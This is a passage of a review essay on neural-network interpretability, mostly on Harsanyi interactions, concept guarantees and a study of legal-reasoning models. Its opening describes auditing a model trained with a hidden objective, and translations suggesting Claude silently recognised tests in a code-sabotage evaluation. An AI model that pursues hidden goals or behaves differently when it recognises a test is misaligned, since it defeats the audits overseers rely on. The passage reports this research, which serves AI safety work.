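This objective doesn't require the description to be true. For a prompt about a man grabbing a carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. An auditor can catch that by rereading the prompt, but an invented claim about what the model is planning is much harder to check. The researchers found that broad themes were more reliable than details, especially themes that recur over neighbouring tokens. They try to confirm important findings by other means.

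Anthropic's researchers have used these translations to investigate a flaw that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The translations suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before it produced any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

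This is probably the best example so far of people using such a tool to find the cause of a real defect. They didn't need the tool to notice the defect, since anyone can see that an answer is in Russian. They might also have found the cause by searching the training data for English prompts with foreign answers. The case shows that the translations can lead people toward a cause, but not how much time they saved.

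The translations also suggested that the model sometimes recognised a test without writing this down. In a test of whether Claude would do damage while writing code, such as deleting important files, the translations suggested this in 16% of transcripts, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. This matters to auditors because good behaviour in a recognised test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The researchers can't directly observe whether the model recognised a test, but they checked the measure by making the tests more realistic and found that it tended to fall, as expected.

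Fraser-Taliente and colleagues directly compared features with translations for AI auditors, again using the model with the fictional paper. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on general text only. An AI auditor with translations but no access to the training data found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of runs. Without translations, it succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The features revealed individual habits, such as the chocolate one, but not the idea that connected them.

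The translator started as a copy of the flawed model, so it already contained what that model had learned about the fictional paper. This helps explain how the translations could mention a paper that was missing from the translator's own training text. The advantage is fair, because an auditor with full access to a model could make such a copy too. The translations also varied by layer, with those from a later layer mentioning specific biases but not reward models.

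When the AI auditor could search the early training text, it often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, and the translations added nothing to plain search. It did worse with access to all the training data, because it mostly looked in the later stages, where it expected the problem to be.

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to break models down into interpretable components and explain how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now focuses more on work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so auditors learn less from reading it. Lindsey considers translation into text tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider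 them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

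## What does a mathematical guarantee about a concept promise?

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University defines concepts with a formula instead of fitting them to examples or activations. Each concept is a set of input variables, such as image patches or words, and theorems relate these concepts exactly to the network's output. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) presented them as concepts that emerge in trained networks. The formula comes from a 1963 paper by John Harsanyi on bargaining between many players, so the group calls these concepts Harsanyi interactions.

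### A head, a body and a watermark

Suppose a network scores how strongly a picture suggests "horse". The picture has three parts: a head (a), a body (b) and a photographer's watermark (c). To hide a part, the analyst covers it with a masking value, such as a grey patch. Write v(T) for the network's score when only the parts in T are visible. The interaction of a set S is then

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

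where |S| is the number of parts in S. For the head and body together, this gives v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none).

| Visible parts | Output v | Interaction I |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Head | 1 | 1 |
| Body | 0 | 0 |
| Watermark | 2 | 2 |
| Head and body | 4 | 3 |
| Head and watermark | 3 | 0 |
| Body and watermark | 2 | 0 |
| All three | 6 | 0 |

*HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to read. The interaction of a set S is the output with S visible, minus the output with everything hidden and the interactions of all smaller sets within S. This remainder appears only when the whole set is visible. Here the head adds 1, the watermark adds 2, and the head and body together add another 3, for a total of 6.

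This is more informative than giving each part its own score. The Shapley value, a common form of feature attribution, divides each interaction equally among its members. The head gets 1 + 3/2 = 2.5, the body 1.5 and the watermark 2. These scores also add up to 6, but they don't show that the body contributes nothing without the head.

Hiding the watermark lowers the score by exactly 2, whatever else is visible. But the mathematics can't show that the watermark is spurious. If part c were the horse's tail instead, the same eight outputs would produce the same interactions, so a person would need to know about horses to tell which network is a concern.

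### What the theorems prove

The matching theorem covers every masked version of the input. For any set S of visible parts,

v(S) = v(none) + the sum of I(T) over all non-empty subsets T of S

With the head and watermark visible, for instance, the interactions add up to 1 + 2 = 3, which is the network's output. The theorem would hold for any network, even an untrained one, or for eight random numbers, because the interactions are just the outputs in another form and can be converted back. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) acknowledge that the interactions might be only a mathematical transformation and not meaningful concepts.

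An explanation with as many numbers as there are outputs is also useless to a reader. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, therefore prove a second theorem, that only a few interactions are large under three conditions:

- No interaction involves more than a certain number of variables.
- On average, the output does not fall as more variables become visible.
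- The average output does not collapse when variables are hidden. Going from m visible variables to m′ must leave at least (m′/m)^p of it, for some constant p.

With p = 1, a network must keep at least half its average output when half the variables are visible. The horse network meets all three conditions. Its interactions involve at most two parts, its average output rises from 0 to 1, 3 and 6 as more parts become visible, and it satisfies the last condition with p = 1.71. So a network can satisfy the theorem while relying on a watermark, because the conditions concern how its confidence responds to masking, not whether its answer has a good basis.

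When the conditions hold, the maximum number of large interactions grows roughly as a power of the number of variables, instead of doubling with each new variable. But this limit is much weaker if positive and negative interactions nearly cancel, because the proof uses averages, and interactions of +100 and −100 can leave an average unchanged.

Ren, Gao and colleagues checked the theorem on three language models, using 1,000 sentences with ten words from each as variables, which gives 1,024 possible sets of words per sentence. For 85% to 90% of the sentences, depending on the model, the average output rose as the second condition requires. The models had about 29 to 51 large interactions per sentence on average, well below the theorem's limit of about 184 to 293. Sentences that violated the condition had more large interactions, 43 to 80 on average, but far fewer than 1,024. Large interactions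 therefore seem to be few even in some cases that the theorem doesn't cover.

Interactions may not be sparse if a network has to judge whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, since every variable matters. Random noise in the output is also a problem, because the formula adds up noise from many masked inputs. For a set of ten variables, it combines 1,024 outputs, so the variance of the noise can be 1,024 times as large as in a single output.

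Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, reduce the three conditions to two: the average output must rise as more variables become visible, and the rise must be smooth. For the numerical part of their argument, they sampled 10,000 possible sequences of average outputs for each setting and reported a value that covers 95% of them. They had no theorem for how much the interactions cancel, so they measured it in real networks.

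### When either word is enough

Harsanyi interactions describe an "and", since the effect requires every member of the set, so they are a clumsy way to describe an "or". In a review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", either word may be enough to make the network's answer negative. If the score changes by 2 when at least one of them is visible, the formula gives 2 for each word and −2 for the pair. With ten interchangeable words, the same simple rule would produce 1,023 non-zero interactions.

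Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, therefore also use OR interactions:

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(N∖T), summed over all subsets T of S

where N∖T means that everything except T is visible. The two words in the review now need only one interaction, with an effect of 2.

To use both kinds, the researchers split the output into one part for AND interactions and another for OR interactions. The matching theorem holds for any split, so a network has many explanations that all reproduce its outputs exactly. Researchers usually search for the split with the smallest total interaction strength, but the search can find different splits. When Chen, Lou and colleagues ran it twice from different starting points on the same language model and sentence, the two lists of the 100 strongest interactions overlapped by only 21%.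 Harsanyi interactions alone don't have this problem, because the masking value fully determines them.

The proposed remedy is to search several networks trained for the same task for interactions they share. That makes sense for studying what networks generally learn, but an auditor who kept only the shared interactions could discard a flaw peculiar to the network she is auditing. She would also keep an interaction based on a watermark that all the networks had learned from the same training pictures.

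### What researchers have observed

No theorem implies that the interactions are meaningful, so evidence that they are must come from experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested image classifiers, language models and a classifier of three-dimensional shapes, with nine or ten variables per input. The models had between 10 and 79 large AND and OR interactions on average. The 100 strongest reproduced the outputs on all masked inputs almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). With ten variables, 100 interactions and a constant therefore approximate 1,024 outputs. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports matching errors close to zero for language models.

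The same interactions often recur in different inputs. For a network that detects glasses in photographs of faces, Zhang and colleagues listed the 100 most frequent large interactions between nine parts of the face. The list contained about a tenth of the 1,024 possible AND and OR interactions but covered 83% of the large ones in an average photograph, far more than chance would produce. For motorbikes represented as 3D points, such a list covered 69%.

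Li and Zhang also found that between 50% and 95% of one network's large interactions were large in another network trained for the same task, compared with under 5% for randomly chosen sets. An interaction usually pushed inputs of the same class in the same direction. These patterns were weaker when the researchers added wrong labels or noise to the training data.

This is fairly good evidence that interactions are more than an arbitrary rewriting of the output, but it is not evidence that the network's reasons are good. If every horse picture in a collection had a watermark in the same corner, the watermark's interaction would recur across those pictures and in any other network trained on the collection.

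The evidence for language models is more mixed. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared open models on the same prompts, again using ten words from each. Pairs of models had 2 to 22 interactions in common and 58 to 78 that they didn't share. For pairs of more advanced models, Lou and colleagues attribute 61% to 77% of the prediction score to the shared interactions.

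Those percentages depend on letting positive and negative effects cancel first. Suppose the shared interactions add 3, another interaction adds 5, and a third subtracts 4. The last two combine to 1, so the measure attributes 3 out of 4, or 75%, to the shared interactions, even though each of the other two effects is larger. Lou and colleagues regard effects that cancel as similar to noise. I think this is too generous for an audit, because an effect that is canceled in one prompt may decide the answer in the next.

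### What replaces a hidden patch?

All these numbers depend on the masking value. Suppose three grey patches side by side slightly raise the network's output for "horse", so that it is 1 instead of 0 when everything is hidden. The other seven outputs stay the same.

| Set | Interaction if v(none) = 0 | Interaction if v(none) = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 0 |
| Body | 0 | −1 |
| Watermark | 2 | 1 |
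| Head and body | 3 | 4 |
| Head and watermark | 0 | 1 |
| Body and watermark | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | −1 |

One changed number has altered all seven interactions. The watermark's own effect has halved, and the head no longer has any effect by itself. Yet the network and the picture are the same, and the matching theorem holds in both columns. (In the second, the interactions add up to 5, and the constant v(none) supplies the missing 1.)

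Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* that, for a simple type of function, m wrong masking values can turn one true interaction into as many as 2^m. They also hid parts of an image and measured how much interaction strength remained or newly appeared, relative to the original image. Lower values are better.

| Masking value | Handwritten digits | Small photographs |
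|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average over all images | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Plausible content given the visible parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned by their method | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The method learns the masking value that produces the simplest explanation, on the principle that the simplest explanation is most likely to be true. In tests on artificial functions where the correct value was known to be either 0 or 1, the learned value was closer to the correct one about 98% of the time. But people usually can't determine the correct value for a real photograph. Finding few interactions is also weaker evidence about the network if analysts chose the masking value because it produces few.

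Many of the masked inputs are unlike anything the network saw in training, so its outputs on them may reveal little about how it treats real pictures. Ren, Zhou and colleagues reply that images that look strange to people don't necessarily make a network behave strangely. They found that white noise triggered far fewer large interactions than normal images. This is somewhat reassuring about noise, but a horse with a grey square covering its head might still trigger something new. Filling the masked area with plausible content would make the image look more natural, but it takes more computation and did worse than the learned values in the table.

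### Ten patches out of twenty-five

The formula requires the network's output for every combination of visible and hidden variables. Ten variables require 1,024 runs, 20 require about a million, and 25 require about 34 million. Lou and colleagues give this amount of computation as a reason they didn't test larger language models. HarsanyiNet, the network that Chen, Lou and colleagues designed in 2023, avoids these runs because each of its internal units represents one interaction. However, an engineer can't use it to inspect a different network she already has.

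Researchers therefore choose a few variables, and that choice can hide a flaw. For their main image tests, Zhang and colleagues divided an early layer's output into 25 blocks and used the ten with the strongest average activation, leaving the other 15 visible throughout.

If the watermark were in one of those 15 blocks, it would never get an interaction of its own. In the horse example, suppose the analyst varies only the head and body. The output is 2 with both parts hidden, 3 with only the head visible, 2 with only the body visible and 6 with both visible. The interactions are 1 for the head and 3 for the head and body together, and the watermark's 2 becomes part of the constant. The explanation matches the network on every masked input the analyst tried, but it doesn't show the watermark.

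### Sets without names

A set of patches or words also needn't match any human idea. In Li and Zhang's motorbike example, the light, front wheel and middle of the frame together raised the score, while the handle, front wheel and front of the frame together usually lowered it. Neither set has an obvious name, and it isn't obvious why one should raise the score and the other lower it. In Lou and colleagues' example, "strong" and "spatial" together made a language model more likely to predict "variation" as the next word. That set is easier to understand, but someone still has to interpret it.

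Chen, Lou and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted mathematical definition of a human concept, and Ren, Gao and colleagues explicitly set cognitive questions aside. Zhang and colleagues note that interactions are not the only way to represent what a network has learned. So an interaction is only a candidate for a concept in the usual sense.

Each interaction is also specific to certain parts of one input. To compare faces and motorbikes, the researchers marked the corresponding parts by hand. If a watermark appears in different corners of different images, an analyst who uses fixed patches will find a different interaction for each corner and must recognise that the watermark causes them all. Masking patches can't isolate a scanner's exposure setting.

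### Guarantees of other kinds

Another guarantee, identifiability, is that a discovery method finds the right components. If two properties, "tag" and "bone spurs", produce a network's activations, their sum and difference can rebuild those activations just as well, but a radiologist would recognise neither mixture. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) gives conditions under which a method recovers the original components, apart from their order and scale. For independent components, it adapts results from independent component analysis, an established technique for separating mixed signals. It also proves two criteria for dependent components, which matter more in an audit because the hospital tag is correlated with the disease. These results could help with the entangled concepts that cause errors in CAVs. But the engineer would have to trust assumptions about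 how the unknown components shape her data, and recovering a component doesn't show that it influences the network's answer.

Completeness means that the concepts contain enough information to recover the model's output. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a measure of this, along with a way to divide the total among the concepts. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove that

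completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The reconstruction error measures how badly the concepts rebuild a layer's activations, and the fidelity error is the resulting change in the output. The completeness error is what remains when the output is predicted from the concepts in the best possible way. The fidelity error can't exceed the reconstruction error multiplied by L, the most that the later layers can magnify a change in the activations. If the reconstruction error is 0.5 and L is 4, the limit is 2. In tests on a standard image classifier, the fidelity error was only about a quarter or a tenth of its limit, depending on the layer. The concepts' separate contributions add up exactly to the reconstructed output if both the decoder and the rest of the network are linear apart from a constant. These guarantees don't ensure that people can recognise a concept, and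 Kůr and colleagues write that its meaning needs separate evaluation. Their theorem covers MCD, which can rebuild the activations perfectly, yet participants in the study by Grobrügge and colleagues found its concepts hard to tell apart.

The third guarantee limits how often an analyst wrongly declares a concept important. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) tests a concept by placing a sequence of bets against the hypothesis that it is irrelevant. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each round multiplies it by 1 + (stake × payoff). If the concept is irrelevant, the bettor can't expect to make money and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so an analyst who waits for a wealth of 20 has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. With a stake of 0.5 and a payoff of 0.4 each round, wealth grows by 20% per round and passes 20 after 17 rounds. Wealth tends to reach 20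 sooner for more important concepts, so the analyst can also rank concepts by how many rounds they take. When the analyst tests many concepts, a separate procedure controls the proportion of false discoveries.

Teneggi and Sulam distinguish between testing whether a concept is related to the model's answer and testing whether it adds information beyond the other concepts. Even a sound arthritis model will give tagged knees higher scores on average if arthritis is more common among them, so the first test would flag the tag. The second test measures whether the tag still matters after accounting for bone spurs and everything else on the analyst's list. It can still flag the tag in a sound model if the list leaves out a sign of arthritis that the model uses. The guarantee also requires sampling realistic values of one concept given the others, from a distribution that Teneggi and Sulam estimate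 from data. Any error in the vector that represents "tag" also carries over to the test.

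## Have guaranteed concepts found flaws that empirical ones missed?

The theorems about Harsanyi interactions ensure that an explanation reproduces the network's output however the analyst masks the input. This guarantee matters to an engineer only if it helps her find flaws that CAVs and discovered concepts miss. Zhang's group's most detailed attempt to find flaws this way is *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), which Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) later published at a major machine learning conference as *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*. The study examines four language models, two general-purpose and two specialised in law, that read a legal case and name the crime.

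### Who hit Charlie?

In one case, Andy and Bob argue with Charlie. Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites Charlie, who is slightly injured. Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie dies. When the researchers asked what crime Andy had committed, SaulLM, a model for English-language law, correctly answered "assault".

To compute interactions, the researchers needed parts of the input that they could hide, so two lawyers with more than ten years' experience chose ten informative phrases per case, such as "with an axe". The rest of the text always stayed visible. The researchers ran the model on all 1,024 combinations of visible and hidden phrases and recorded its score for the verdict each time. This score is the sum of log(p / (1 − p)) over the verdict's tokens, where p is each token's probability. They then computed AND and OR interactions from the scores.

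Sixteen legal experts and volunteers then sorted the phrases by majority vote. They labelled "chased", "with an axe", "bit" and "slightly injured" as relevant to Andy's crime, and "morning" and "had an argument" as irrelevant. They labelled "hit", "with a shovel", "injuring" and "death" as forbidden, because they describe what Bob did.

An AND interaction counts as reliable if it contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden one. The researchers divide an OR interaction equally among its phrases and count the relevant phrases' portion as reliable. The overall measure is

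reliable share = total size of reliable effects / total size of all large effects

where size ignores the sign. The table shows six of SaulLM's interactions for this case.

| Phrases | Type | Effect on the score for "assault" | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| slightly injured | AND | +0.47 | Reliable |
| bit | AND | +0.33 | Reliable |
| bit, slightly injured | OR | +0.10 | Reliable |
| death | AND | −1.04 | Unreliable |
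| with a shovel | AND | +0.93 | Unreliable |
| injuring | AND | +0.19 | Unreliable |

For these six alone, the reliable share is 0.90 / 3.06, or 29%. For all the large interactions in the case, it was 41.5%, and for a Chinese legal model it was 44.5%. The researchers report that across 100 cases from each of several legal datasets, more than half of the interactions were unreasonable or wrong, although the verdicts looked correct. In the individual cases they describe, the share ranged from about 30% to 87%.

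These numbers don't mean that bad reasons produced more than half of each verdict. The three unreliable effects in the table nearly cancel out, adding only 0.08 to the score, while the reliable ones add 0.90. If the formula let positive and negative effects cancel first, the reliable share of these six effects would be 92%. Lou and colleagues, from the same group, did let effects cancel when they compared language models. How alarming the same interactions look therefore depends on the formula.

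As a baseline, a model that reacted equally strongly to each of the ten phrases individually would score 40% here, because four are relevant. SaulLM's 41.5% suggests that it barely distinguished Andy's actions from Bob's. It scored 76.9% in a case about a fistfight, also with four relevant phrases out of ten, but that case had no forbidden phrases, which makes a high score easier to get.

The labels are also somewhat disputable. Three of the 16 annotators considered "hit" relevant to Andy's crime, and one considered "death" relevant. In some legal systems, a person who joins an attack can share responsibility for its outcome.

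Even so, the shovel's influence is a plausible flaw. A simpler method would probably have found it, because all three unreliable interactions in the table consist of a single phrase. An auditor could use feature attribution, or delete the sentence about Bob and see how the score for "assault" changes. Small interactions dominated in the study, so looking at combinations added less than it might have. The researchers think this challenges the idea that language models reason in long chains. But the prompt they describe asked for the charge in one word, so the models could not write out any reasoning.

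### A judge, a volunteer and a programmer

The clearest flaw the study found was in how SaulLM handled a text in which two men with a knife rob Andy on his way home from work. The model labelled the crime "robbery" when Andy was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but "not mentioned" when he was a volunteer or a programmer. This is a real defect, because the victim's occupation has no bearing on whether a robbery took place.

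The researchers had added the occupation to the text themselves to test for this kind of bias, so the flaw was known in the sense that they knew where to look. Anyone who thought of swapping the word could have found it from the changed verdict, without any interactions.

The reliable share would have hidden the bias. It stayed between about 81% and 84% for every occupation, including those with wrong verdicts. One interaction combined the occupation with "a day's work" and "belongings", and its effect fell from 0.22 to 0.06 when "volunteer" replaced "judge". The formula counted this interaction as reliable because "belongings" was relevant and the annotators had labelled the occupation irrelevant but not forbidden. An auditor who read the interactions one by one might have noticed the occupation, but one who relied on the summary score would probably have approved the model.

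The 16 annotators judged only phrases. Nobody used the interactions to decide whether to trust SaulLM, so the study doesn't measure whether the interactions help people judge a model. It does suggest a sensible division of labour, in which people label ten phrases and software sorts up to 2,046 interactions. People then don't have to spot a bad interaction in a long list, but this works only for phrases that someone has chosen and labelled correctly.

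### Complexity as a warning sign

Zhang's group has also used interactions to judge whole networks, mainly by measuring each interaction's order, which is the number of variables in it. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024), Ren, Zhang and colleagues prove that a network's interactions change in two phases during training. An untrained network has mostly medium-order interactions. In the first phase, these disappear and low-order ones grow. In the second, the network learns interactions of increasingly high order, which tend to generalise worse to new data.

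The theory predicts the mix of interaction orders during training, and its predictions matched what the researchers observed in networks for images, text and three-dimensional shapes. However, it mainly explains overfitting after the fact. The second phase begins at about the time the gap between training and test loss starts to grow, and engineers already plot that gap. Interactions would be more useful for detecting overfitting if they revealed it earlier, or did so reliably when no test data was available.

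Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023) state their prediction in their title, *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*. A Bayesian network stores each weight as a probability distribution instead of a single number, so its calculations always contain some noise. They approximate this by adding noise to an ordinary network's inputs and early layers, then prove that high-order interactions are more sensitive to such noise and therefore harder to learn.

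To see why in a simplified case, suppose an interaction's effect is the product of its variables, and independent noise changes each variable by about 20%. An interaction with ten variables then varies by about 69%. In the experiments, high-order interactions were weaker in Bayesian networks than in ordinary ones. The proof covers only one common kind of Bayesian network, and the researchers rely on earlier work for the claim that complex interactions are easier to attack. Their result could help someone choose a type of network, but it doesn't identify a flaw in any particular one.

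An interaction's order is a poor guide to whether it is a shortcut, because shortcuts are often simple. If a knee model reacts to the hospital tag alone, and the tag fits within one patch, that is an interaction of order one. There is no particular reason to expect a Bayesian network to avoid learning it, and a test for overfitting won't flag it. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) separates interactions by the shape of their distribution over orders, and associates a distribution that declines towards higher orders with good generalisation. As a low-order interaction, the tag would be consistent with that pattern.

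*Quantifying and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN* (2025) tests interactions individually. It trains a second network on the test samples and checks whether each interaction is also large in that network and pushes the answer in the same direction. If the test X-rays came from the same hospitals, the second network would probably learn the tag too, and the tag would pass the test. X-rays from a hospital without tags would solve this problem, but the engineer could then just measure the first network's accuracy on them.

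*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that a language model's interactions can change greatly between two prompts with the same meaning, even when its answer stays the same. This could be a sign that the answer will change with another wording. It could also come from the method, because the search for AND and OR interactions can produce quite different lists for the same model and sentence. The difference between two prompts would need to be clearly larger than the difference between two runs on the same prompt before it could be attributed to the model.

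### Contributions that add up

Other researchers have built guarantees into more familiar kinds of concepts. *FaCT* describes an image classifier that calculates its scores from the features of a sparse autoencoder, so that the features' contributions add up exactly to each score. In one example, a concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

This works because the classifier is made of B-cos layers. For an input x and a weight vector w of length one, a unit in such a layer computes

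output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1)

where cos(w, x) is the cosine similarity between the two and B is a constant. With w = (0.6, 0.8), x = (4, 3) and B = 2, the output is 4.8 × 0.96 ≈ 4.61. The cosine simply rescales the weights for this input, so each of the two inputs contributes 2.30. The same reasoning extends through many layers, which lets the researchers trace a score back to concepts and each concept back to pixels.

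An input's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. If the first input in this example drops to zero, the cosine changes as well, and the output falls by 2.69 to 1.92, although the input's contribution was 2.30. The researchers therefore also tested their contributions by deleting concepts from the most to the least important. Scores fell faster when concepts were ranked by contribution than when they were ranked by approximate measures of importance, including the kind that CRAFT uses. This is good evidence that exact contributions can identify influential concepts better than empirical estimates. But the test had no planted flaw, so it doesn't show that an auditor using the older measures would have missed anything.

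The guarantee covers only how much each concept contributes to the model's output. The concepts come from a fitted dictionary, and a person still has to work out what each one means. In the user study, 38 volunteers rated the concepts as more interpretable than single channels of a B-cos network. The volunteers didn't compare them with concepts from CRAFT or ACE, and they weren't asked to find flaws in a model.

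Adding heatmaps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point out of five. However, the reported results cover only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without heatmaps. Some of those scores would have been low by chance, so a second group of raters would probably have scored the same concepts a little higher even without heatmaps.

*FaCT* also explains an error in which the model labelled a basketball picture "volleyball". Concepts such as the ball, jerseys and limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball scores. This helps explain the confusion, but the error was already visible. Years earlier, ACE had found that a different network relied on basketball jerseys, without such a guarantee. An engineer would also have to replace an existing network to benefit, since the exact sums hold only for a model built this way.

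### Fairies in a field

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee about sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a set that keeps the model's answer unchanged when the method erases every other concept. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the answer. Both must be minimal, meaning that the set no longer qualifies if any concept is removed from it. If "hospital tag" alone were an abductive explanation for "arthritis", an engineer would have good reason to suspect that the model is flawed.

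Proving that a set of concepts is enough requires checking it alongside every combination of the other concepts. With 300 concepts this is impossible, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the model away from its original answer, which makes a single run sufficient. They report evidence for this assumption, but a shortcut could violate it. Suppose a model answers "husky" from fur alone, "wolf" from fur and snow, and "husky" from fur, snow and blue eyes. For a picture with all three, fur passes the single-run check, although fur is not enough when snow is visible and the eyes are not.

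Canizales and colleagues applied the method to standard classifiers of photographs and satellite images. The concept "harbour" alone was enough for a classifier to label some pictures as ships, and "forest" alone was enough for some deer, both of which are believable shortcuts. The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to label which concepts were relevant to each task, and many explanations mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts. They conclude that their explanations can be used to detect spurious reasoning.

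Some of the results are much harder to believe. For satellite images of annual crops, the most widely applicable explanations included "fairy" and "coal", and one for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The direction for "fairy" seems more likely to represent something else in the fields than fairies. The directions come from CLIP's representations of words, and for other models the method has to translate activations into CLIP's space and back. The researchers suggest that poor translation may explain why one type of network appeared to use more irrelevant concepts. But "fairy" and "sausage" came from tests of CLIP itself, which shouldn't need translation. The guarantee covers the effect of erasing a direction, but doesn't ensure that the direction has the right name.

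The method can also produce thousands of explanations. For images of lakes that one network mistook for pasture, one version found an average of more than 10,000 abductive explanations per image. In most of the cases studied, a greedy search reduced such lists to at most ten explanations that together covered all the images. Nobody used these shortlists in the main experiments, and the models had no planted flaw to check the results against.

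Empirical methods have also found flaws of this kind. Vitry and colleagues, for instance, used discovered concepts to identify water and land backgrounds in a bird classifier. An engineer could also test the harbour explanation directly with pictures of ships on the open sea.

### Is exactness what auditors lack?

A fair comparison would test a guaranteed method and an empirical one on the same model with the same planted flaw. *SPEX* (2025), from outside Zhang's group, comes closest, although it compares interactions with feature attribution rather than with empirically defined concepts. Its example is a language model's wrong answer to an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no dilemma.

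Feature attribution scored each word separately. The interactions also showed that the combination of two mentions of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards its mistake, which suggests that the model had memorised the original puzzle. This is a better clue than four separate scores, and an auditor could check it by rewriting the puzzle without those words. But someone who knew the original might well have guessed the cause from the wrong answer.

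Computation is becoming less of an obstacle to such tests. *SPEX* can handle around 1,000 input variables, but it needs tens of thousands of model runs. Butler (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reports a method that needs a tenth as many runs and reproduces outputs 20% more faithfully than scores for single variables. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* describes interactions as increasingly practical for debugging in industry.

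The argument for guarantees is that people can't make good decisions with false explanations. TCAV gave colour the maximum score for a network that ignored it. In tests by Pahde and colleagues, the measured influence of an artefact fell to zero in three networks that still failed when the artefact was present. Interactions would have made the second mistake harder to make. If the timestamp on the endoscopy images were one of the variables, the interactions would have to reproduce the network's output both with and without it, so any large difference between the two outputs would have to appear in the explanation.

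Interactions would not have helped with the coloured bars, because a mask that hides a bar's colour also hides the bar. A more general objection is that masked inputs are unrealistic. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) replies that a network's odd behaviour on them is part of what the method is meant to measure, not an error in the measurement. This position is consistent, but a hospital mainly needs to know how the network treats ordinary X-rays.

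Interactions are the masked outputs in another form, so any flaw they reveal is already present in those outputs. Two of the outputs would be enough to reveal the timestamp flaw. Interactions can therefore help only by making the information easier for people to understand, which the legal study didn't test.

The opposing argument is that people often fail to recognise a flaw even when the explanation is correct. In Müller and Klausing's railway experiment, the model was imaginary, so the explanations couldn't be unfaithful, and a theoretical guarantee would not have changed what participants saw. Even so, few of them objected to the repeated background.

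For unknown flaws, failing to recognise a concept looks like a more serious problem than an inaccurate concept score. An engineer who already suspects that the network relies on a tag can check a doubtful score by covering the tag and running the network again. But an engineer who sees an accurate list of interactions and doesn't realise that one of the patches is a tag has no reason to run that check.
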